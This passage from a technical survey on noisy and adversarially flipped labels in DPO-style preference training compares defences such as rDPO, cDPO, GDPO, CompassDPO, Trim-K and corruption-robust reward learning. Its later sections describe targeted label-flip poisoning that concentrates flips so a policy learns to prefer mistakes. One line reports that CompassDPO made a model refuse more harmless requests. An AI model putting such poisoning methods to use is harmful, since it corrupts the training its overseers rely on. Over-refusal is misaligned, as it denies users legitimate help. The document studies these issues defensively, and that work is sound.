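With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The Bradley-Terry margin is log(q/(1 − q)), so the fit gives 1.05 instead of the 2.20 it would give without label errors. The next table shows the fitted margin for other cases.

| True preference | True margin | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
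| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

As long as the flip rate ε is below 0.5, the better alternative is still preferred more often, so enough labels will recover the correct order even if 30% are flipped, but not the sizes of the margins. Even a unanimous preference appears in only a fraction 1 − ε of the labels, so no fitted margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. The margins of clear preferences therefore shrink most, and a reward model will underrate the difference between a blunder and a slightly weaker step.

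The shrunken margins are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose a beats b by 2.2 and b beats c by 2.2, so a beats c by 4.4. With 20% of the labels flipped, the first two margins shrink to 1.05 each, which implies a margin of 2.1 for a over c. The direct comparison gives only 1.3, so no set of rewards fits all three margins.

### Why DPO gives flipped pairs so much weight

Let w be the recorded winner of a pair, l the recorded loser, and m the policy's margin for w over l. Since the derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m), the gradient of the DPO loss L(w, l) = −log σ(m) is

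∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(w) − ∇ log π_θ(l) ].

The weight σ(−m) is 0.05 when the policy ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3. Flipping that pair's label changes m to −3 and raises the weight to 0.95, so one flipped pair cancels about 20 correctly labeled ones.

This limits how large a margin training can produce. The gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel when (1 − ε)σ(−m) = εσ(m), where m is now the margin in the right direction. This gives m = log((1 − ε)/ε), the same ceiling as before. With only 5% of labels flipped, the ceiling is 2.9.

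That balance holds if the model has to treat similar pairs alike. A large model can instead memorise individual flips, because many datasets label each pair only once. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that, for a simple class of policies, a flip shifts a pair's gradient by the same amount throughout training. The gradients of correctly labelled pairs shrink as the policy learns them, so flips make up a growing share of the total gradient.

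*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a concentration in a small model, Pythia-2.8B, trained for three passes over a safety dataset. The 30% of pairs with the largest gradients accounted for a growing share of each update, while accuracy on held-out preferences stagnated or fell. However, a large gradient doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since difficult pairs with correct labels also have large gradients.

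### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels by treating each one as right with probability 1 − ε:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

The weight becomes (1 − ε) − σ(m). It reaches zero when the policy's preference for the recorded winner is 1 − ε and turns negative beyond that, which discourages memorising. But smoothing doesn't undo the flips. In the example above, the flips lowered the recorded preference from 0.9 to 0.74. Smoothing lowers it again, to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, and the fitted margin falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

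Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, uses

L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that this is unbiased, take a pair whose label would be (a, b) without noise. The dataset contains (a, b) with probability 1 − ε and (b, a) with probability ε, so the average loss is

{ (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(a, b) − εL(b, a)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(b, a) − εL(a, b)] } / (1 − 2ε)

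= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(a, b) / (1 − 2ε) = L(a, b).

A third option is to include flips in the probability model itself:

L_flip = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ].

Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, follow Chowdhury and colleagues in objecting that this loss is biased. Its average does differ from the clean loss, but its minimum is still at the true preference. If the true preference for a is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the dataset records a as the winner 74% of the time, and the best fit is σ(m) = 0.9.

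The next table gives the weights when the policy prefers the better step by a margin of 3 and ε is 0.2. The last column is 80% of the weight for correct labels minus 20% of the weight for flipped ones. A positive number means training widens the margin.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.05 |
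| Flips in the probability model | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| DPO with no flips in the data | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |

rDPO gives the flipped pair even more weight than DPO does. The method still works because it also raises the weight of the correct pairs, which outnumber the flipped ones. The weight on any pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here, so a model that can fit each pair separately will keep widening every margin, including those of flipped pairs. The correction is right on average over many similar pairs, but it doesn't prevent the model from memorising flipped labels.

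It also needs more data. At the start of training, each rDPO gradient is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as the clean one, although the average is the same. The random error in an average over n pairs is therefore roughly proportional to

1 / ((1 − 2ε)√n).

Keeping that error fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%.

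### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both cDPO and rDPO need a value for the flip rate ε, which people rarely know. Suppose the true preference is 0.9 and the true flip rate is 0.2, so the recorded preference is 0.74. If the user sets ε to e, rDPO fits a preference of (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Assumed rate | Fitted preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
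| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | unlimited |

If the assumed error rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains, which is still better than no correction. An assumed rate that is too high is more dangerous. At 0.30, the formula gives a target preference probability above 1, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows until training stops.

Estimating ε closely enough requires checking many labels. If someone reviews 100 labels and finds 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, and 28% is high enough to remove the minimum in this example. Disagreement between annotators is a poor substitute for checking because it includes real differences of opinion.

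### Treating each pair differently

A single ε treats a toss-up and a clear preference alike. Geometric DPO (GDPO), the method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, gives each pair a soft label s between 0.5 and 1, which estimates the probability that people prefer the recorded winner. It replaces the probabilities of the two responses with weighted geometric averages of both, and the loss simplifies to

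L_GDPO = −log σ( (2s − 1) m ).

GDPO weights each pair by (2s − 1) · σ(−(2s − 1)m), where s is the soft label and m is the policy's margin, so a pair with s = 0.5 has no effect. cDPO can use the same soft labels, but its weight is s − σ(m), which moves the policy's preference probability σ(m) towards s. If s is 0.55 and the margin is 2, the weight is −0.33 under cDPO, which shrinks the margin, and only 0.05 under GDPO, which slightly increases it.

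The researchers got their soft labels by asking PaLM 2-L which response was better and using the probabilities of its two possible answers. They averaged over both orders of the responses to reduce position bias. If every pair had the same soft label, GDPO would just be DPO with a smaller β, so its benefit depends on labels that separate clear pairs from close ones.

Dr. DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation, which allows for data that differ somewhat from the recorded sample. It does not require soft labels or a value for ε. Liu and colleagues describe it as a more conservative objective that makes training less sensitive to pairs with a high loss.

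Their own method, CompassDPO, uses the policy's margin to decide which pairs to distrust. It makes two changes to each batch:

1. After the first 30% of training, it replaces the loss of a few pairs with (1 − c)L(w, l) + cL(l, w). This is cDPO with a separate smoothing value c for each pair. The pairs with c above zero are those where the policy disagrees most strongly with the label, and c can average at most 0.3 over the batch.
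2. It finds the 70th percentile τ of the losses in the batch and pulls each higher loss towards it, to (1 − λ)L + λτ. The value of λ is largest for the highest losses.

For a flipped pair with a margin of −3, setting c = 0.5 cuts the weight from 0.95 to 0.45. But a correct label can give the same margin when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, so the method can also preserve the policy's errors. Liu and colleagues found that without the initial waiting period, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO. They also found that limiting high losses helped more than smoothing the suspicious pairs.

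### Experiments with random flips

The GDPO researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on about 60,000 pairs of everyday plans and flipped up to 30% of the labels. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's plan to one from PaLM 2-L.

| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
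| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

GDPO has the highest score in every row, but it isn't more robust than DPO, since it lost 4.4 points between 0% and 30% flips and DPO lost 3.6. Each result comes from one training run and 861 test tasks, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so GDPO's lead in the rows with flips is small relative to the error. The same model supplied the training labels and judged the results. DPO's modest loss is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which random flips shrink margins without reversing the order.

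cDPO did worse than plain DPO by 7 points without flips and by 9 to 10 points with them. The paper's explanation is that cDPO models preferences well but generates worse text. It was the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the judge would prefer, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar pairs. This suggests that label smoothing may suit a reward model better than a policy. cDPO did beat DPO, by 1 to 2 points, when the researchers trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Those two datasets conflict because one favours detailed answers and the other favours short refusals.

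Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's data, and report that it withstood noisy labels better than plain DPO and other remedies. Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They flipped a fixed share of the labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B for one pass over the data. They then measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the preferred answer in the dataset, and used a separate safety classifier to measure the share of unsafe answers.

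| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Before training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe answers 73.3% of the time, so flipping 30% of the labels erased most of DPO's gains. CompassDPO did best at every flip rate. Its lead over DPO in win rate was 15.7 points without added flips and 13.3 points with 30%, so most of its advantage does not depend on the added flips. The original labels may already contain many errors, or the method may train better for some other reason.

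Increased caution may explain part of the improvement. In a test with another model, Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO.

Results on the unaltered data suggest that the differences between DPO, cDPO and rDPO could instead come from how much each method trains the model. On three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, rDPO's win rate was 7 to 13 points above DPO's, while cDPO's was 1 to 10 points below it. rDPO increases the weight of every pair and cDPO reduces it, but all the methods had the same learning rate and one pass over the data. Tuning the length of training separately for each method would help to test this explanation. Liu and colleagues took the settings for each baseline from the original papers, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when ε is wrong.

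### Noise in the scores of segments

Shashidhar and colleagues studied errors in finer-grained labels. They started from 2D-DPO, a method that splits each response at punctuation marks and scores every segment from 0 to 4 for qualities such as correctness and clarity. The scores then weight the log-probability ratios of the segments. For each pair of segments, the loss is

−log σ( r_w d_w − r_l d_l ),

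where r is a segment's score and d is β times the log of its probability under the policy divided by that under the reference.

The noise model subtracts a random amount δ between 0 and 1 from the scores in the preferred response and adds it to the scores in the rejected one. The robust version samples a new δ for each training pair, so the policy learns under many different errors. The experiments used Pythia-6.9B, trained on a general helpfulness dataset with 6,400 prompts.

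| Method | Noise in training | Noise in evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | 58.9% |
| 2D-DPO | no | no | 43.3% |
| 2D-DPO | no | yes | 37.2% |
| Robust 2D-DPO | yes | yes | 45.6% |

Plain DPO beat every version that used segment scores by at least 13 points. The loss may be partly responsible, because a high score for a segment in the rejected response makes training lower that segment's probability more strongly.

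Shashidhar and colleagues also never trained ordinary 2D-DPO on noisy scores, so they didn't test whether the robust version learns better from bad labels. Their noise always narrows the gap between the two responses, whereas real scoring errors can also widen it. They propose an rDPO-style correction for flipped preferences between whole responses, but the printed formula subtracts a multiple of the loss from itself and returns the uncorrected loss.

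### Why flips in step pairs are not random

Step pairs made from rollouts violate the assumption of a single flip rate. In the earlier example, the flip rate was 14% overall, but 31% for close pairs and almost zero for pairs with a blunder. If rDPO uses 14% for every pair, it undercorrects the close pairs, fitting a preference probability of 0.76 for a step that is always better. For pairs with a blunder, the target is 1.19, which is impossible for a probability, so training widens those margins without limit. The policy would learn even more about avoiding blunders and too little about choosing between reasonable steps.

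Rollout counts can supply a separate soft label for each pair. If one step succeeds in six of eight rollouts and its sibling in four, the probability that the first has the higher true success rate is about 0.83, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand. For eight successes against one, the probability is above 0.999. GDPO would multiply the first margin by 0.67 and leave the second almost unchanged. Xie, Goyal and colleagues used visit counts from their tree search in a similar way, which amounts to cDPO with a different ε for each pair.

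Soft labels of this kind account only for random sampling error. They don't help with faulty steps that the model usually corrected later, because more rollouts make the wrong label look more certain. Suppose 10% of all pairs involve such steps and have a flip rate of 60%, while the overall rate is 20%. A true preference probability of 0.9 then appears as 0.42 in those pairs, which reverses the order. Applying rDPO with ε = 0.2 lowers it further, to 0.37, so the correction makes the error worse.

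Flips in step pairs aren't independent either. If one step gets a lucky set of rollouts, its score is too high in every pair that includes it. With five sibling steps, a single bad estimate can flip up to four pairs. These errors don't average out as independent ones would, so the data requirement calculated for rDPO is too low here.

All the flip experiments above used whole responses about plans, sentiment, helpfulness or safety. The closest evidence for reasoning steps comes from the tree-search experiment by Xie, Goyal and colleagues. They raised accuracy by using reference solutions to clean up the labels, and did not correct the loss for flips.

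## Deliberately corrupted preference labels

Random flips shrink the fitted margins but usually leave the better alternative ahead, and rDPO can undo the shrinkage if it is given the right flip rate. An adversary's flips may not average out this way, because the adversary can make them all on the same kind of comparison.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 step pairs, 80 of them about one kind of mistake, and 5% of all labels are wrong. Random flips would reverse about four of the 80, and the policy would still learn to avoid the mistake. An adversary could put all 50 flips among those 80 pairs. The labels would then favor the better step in only 30 of them, or 37.5%, and the policy would learn to prefer the mistake. As with clustered rollout errors, rDPO set to the 5% average error rate would slightly strengthen that preference. A spot check of 100 random labels would find about five errors whether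 the flips were random or targeted.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labellers may misreport their preferences to pull the final policy towards their own beliefs and goals. Several published studies have found that corrupting a small, deliberately chosen part of a preference dataset can shift the trained model. However, in their work on label-flip attacks, Yang and colleagues cite a proof that misleading the training by adding new pairs may take a large number of them.

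### How much one flip can change

Yang and colleagues base their defence on a property of log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each response y by a fixed list of features ψ(x, y) and learns one weight per feature:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. For a pair with better response w and worse response l, let v = ψ(x, w) − ψ(x, l) be the feature difference and m the policy's margin for w. The gradient of the DPO loss is

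- −β · σ(−m) · v if the label is correct;
- β · σ(m) · v if the label is flipped.

Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the gradients before and after a label flip always differ by βv. At a margin of 0, for example, a flip changes the gradient from −0.5βv to 0.5βv.

At the start of training, when all margins are 0, flipping labels at random at rate ε multiplies the average gradient by about 1 − 2ε, which shortens it but keeps its direction. Flipping deliberately selected labels can also change the direction.

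Flipping a pair can shift its gradient by at most the length of βv. Swapping the two responses reverses v but doesn't change its length, so a defender can calculate this bound for every pair before training, even if the data is already corrupted.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. The defender has to supply K, which should be at least the number of flipped labels.

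Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones a lower weight,

exp(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ),

where rank 1 is the highest score. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The top pair therefore had a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 had 0.30, and the weights rose to almost 1 at the cutoff.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar precaution for labels that arrive during training. Its adversary sees each clean label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner is given an upper limit on the number of flips. It sets each comparison's weight before the label exists, so flipping the label cannot change that weight.

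### What the bounds guarantee

Yang and colleagues compare the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient that plain DPO would have on the full dataset with clean labels. They split the difference into two parts:

- The clean bias comes from discarding K pairs, and would exist even if every label were right. It is at most 4βK/N, where N is the number of pairs.
- The surviving attack effect comes from flipped pairs that Trim-K kept. It is at most K · s/(N − K), where s is the highest score among the kept pairs.

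With β = 0.1, K = 100 and N = 10,000, the clean bias is at most 0.004, or 2% of the largest gradient one pair can produce (2β, because the features have length at most 1). The surviving attack effect adds at most about 0.002.

These bounds don't prove that trimming helps. In plain DPO, K flips shift the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is no more than 0.002 here. The score-based bound for Trim-K is that sum plus further terms, so it is never lower than plain DPO's bound.

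Trimming can still reduce the actual error if the discarded pairs provide much the same training signal as the others. Suppose the 100 highest scores are all 0.2 and no other score exceeds 0.05. An attack could shift plain DPO's gradient by up to 0.002 but Trim-K's by only 0.0005. Trim-K then has the better worst case if its clean bias, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0025, is below 0.0015.

The proof assumes that training stays within a distance R of the reference policy's parameters, which lets it turn a bound on gradient error into a bound on the final policy. Without this limit, the loss can become almost flat, and small gradient errors can add up. An error of 0.006 at every step, with a learning rate of 0.25, could move the parameters by 150 over 100,000 steps. Within that distance, the loss has curvature of at least μ, so the final parameters differ from those of clean DPO by at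 most the gradient error divided by μ.

However, μ can be too small for the bound to be useful. With β = 0.1 and the main experiment's 384 features, μ is at most 0.000026, so a gradient error of 0.006 gives a limit of at least about 230. If R is 10, two training runs can't end more than 20 apart even without the bound.

Adding the regularisation term (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss tightens the limit. The term raises the curvature to μ + λ, but it also pulls the policy towards the reference, which adds up to λR to the gradient error. With λ = 0.001 and R = 10, the limit falls to about 16.

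### Which defence worked against which flips

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. A small, frozen text model supplied the features. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learned from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower values mean a policy is closer to clean DPO, but not necessarily that its responses are better.

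| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
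| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, although it had the true flip rate both times. Its minimum weight per pair, which is 0.75 for ε = 0.3, keeps pushing the policy towards every recorded winner. When an attack has changed the average direction of the recorded preferences, that push can drive the policy further the wrong way.

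Hard trimming (Trim-K) did best when the flips fell on the highest-scoring pairs, but those are exactly the pairs it removes. Under the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. This cut the share of flipped labels from 30% to about 25%, but it also discarded nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs with high scores, and trimming did worse than plain DPO.

Regularisation accounts for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, lowering the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without any trimming. Hard trimming then lowered it to 0.118. Removing random pairs instead of high-scoring ones was 0.009 worse, so the scores carry some useful information. WDPO, a method designed for shifts in the data, did slightly better still. Its penalty also discourages moving away from the reference policy, which may be why its results hardly changed across columns.

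A second experiment ran the targeted attack on 6,000 training pairs each from SHP, UltraFeedback-Binarized and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The divergences in this experiment cover only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Regularised DPO | Regularised Trim-K | Regularised Soft-Trim-K |
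|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

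With 30% of labels flipped, regularisation again accounted for most of the benefit, and trimming improved on it by at most 0.004. With 5% flipped, regularisation did more damage than the attack. Even at 10%, the regularised methods did worse than plain DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The defence is therefore hardest to justify at the small corruption rates that seem most likely in practice.

### The cost of a misjudged K

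The guarantee requires K to be at least the number of flips, but if K is too high, the method discards or downweights good data. On clean SHP data, setting K to 30% of the pairs moved the policy away from clean DPO by 0.018 with hard trimming and by 0.007 with soft trimming.

Yang and colleagues also fixed the targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied K from 0 to 32% of the pairs. On HH-RLHF, the divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110 for unregularised Trim-K but stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 for the regularised version. When they chose the best K for each run on held-out pairs, unregularised Trim-K did best with no trimming in eight of nine runs. Choosing K this way requires the policy trained on clean labels, which a real defender doesn't have.

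### Beyond log-linear policies

In a language model, the features change during training. A flip still shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, but that difference now depends on the current parameters. A score calculated before training may therefore become inaccurate, and the loss may lack the curvature that the proof requires.

Yang and colleagues also tested a nonlinear policy with eight hidden units and 272 parameters, on top of frozen text features. With 30% targeted flips, the average divergence over three runs was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 training steps lowered the divergence of regularised Trim-K to 0.106. The pattern matches the log-linear results, but a result from a network this small is weak evidence about models with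 billions of parameters.

The frozen features also limit the main experiment. In about 22% of the SHP pairs, the two responses had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. The features were probably identical because the text model read only the first 256 tokens of prompt and response together, and long prompts left no room for the response. In a real language model, flips in those pairs could matter.

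### Corruption-robust reward learning

Other methods look for labels that fit badly with the rest. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own correction δ, so that the probability of the recorded preference becomes σ(m + δ), and add a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. For a given reward model, the best correction is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 ).

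In effect, no pair can have a training weight above λ. With λ = 0.2, the weight of a flipped pair with a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.2, while a correct pair with a margin of 3 keeps its weight of 0.05.

The proof allows corruption that someone chose deliberately. For a finite table of prompts and responses, it bounds the squared error in the reward by a constant times

(4s + C · number of prompt-response combinations) / n,

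where s is the number of corrupted pairs, n is the number of all pairs and C is a constant. If s is no larger than the number of combinations, the error shrinks about as fast as it would with clean data. If the corrupted share stays at 5%, however, the first term stays at 0.2 however large the dataset grows. The proof also limits the size of each corruption, whereas a label that someone is certain to reverse corresponds to an infinitely large one.

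Bukharin and colleagues report that the DPO version of their method beat plain DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B, including when labels were randomly flipped. But a method that uses poor fit to identify bad labels can fail when flips are concentrated. In the example with 80 pairs, 50 labels are flipped, so the 30 correct ones can look like outliers unless other data contradict the flips.

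Even ordinary label flips are hard to identify in a language model. In the flip-rate experiments of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), at most half of the pairs the method flagged had actually been flipped, so it lowers the weight of suspicious pairs instead of reversing their labels.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can change a share ε of the pairs in any way, including the responses themselves. Its basic method alternates between fitting a reward model and selecting the share 1 − ε of the pairs that the model explains best for the next fit. It then trains a policy with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

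The limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one depends on how well the data cover the possible features. With uniform coverage, the limit grows almost in proportion to the corruption rate ε. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4), so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% cuts the limit by half or by 29%, respectively.

This guarantee concerns the true reward, while Trim-K's concerns closeness to clean DPO, which may itself have learned a poor policy. But the true-reward guarantee assumes linear rewards and transitions, and its constants are large. With ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, the √ε limit is about 316 before further constants are included, which is ten times the largest possible total reward. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world and leave language models to future work.

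### Corrupted labellers and step preferences

None of these experiments used preferences between reasoning steps, and the closest work on PRMs studies other problems, so the effect of deliberate corruption on step preferences has to be inferred. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses flipped step labels but assumes that every label flips independently at the same rate. Juneja and colleagues train against an adversary that writes wrong steps, but the labels stay correct.

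The main difference is probably that one bad source can corrupt many related labels. If a labeller wrongly marks step 2 of the sound fraction solution as the first error, steps 2 to 6 are all labelled incorrect under the DeepMind rule. In a search tree, one false score can reverse every pair that includes that step. Since K counts pairs, a defender has to convert the number of corrupt labellers into a number of pairs. If 50 labellers each supply 2,000 pairs, allowing for one corrupt labeller means setting K to 2,000, and allowing for three means setting it to 6,000. If a single compromised model judge labels everything, K equals N and trimming leaves no data.

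Trim-K's scores may also work poorly for step pairs. "5x = 6x − 14" and "5x = 6x − 7" look almost the same, so a general text model would probably give them similar features, and the pair would get a low score. Two valid steps in very different words would score higher. Trimming could then discard pairs that differ only in style and keep a pair whose flipped label marks the incorrect step as preferred.

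Knowing who supplied each label could help. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) notes that when an adversary can corrupt any share ε of individual samples, the estimated distribution will unavoidably have an error of at least ε. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) shows that the error can fall to about ε/√k if the corruption is confined to a share ε of the sources, each supplying k samples. With 5% of sources corrupt and 100 samples from each, the error would be about 0.005 instead of 0.05. The error falls because honest sources vary less as each supplies more samples, so a corrupt source can distort its samples less without standing out.

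This works only if honest sources mostly agree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. An honest rater's labels can also shift together, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) attributes to changes in the rater's state during the work. Labellers should agree more often about whether an algebraic step is valid than about harm, so an unusual pattern of step labels would be easier to spot.

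Screening labellers by average accuracy is not enough, because someone who reversed one label in twenty, all on a single kind of mistake, could easily pass the 75% agreement test used for PRM800K. It would be safer to compare labellers separately on each kind of step and to have a second person or a formal checker review a sample of each labeller's work.
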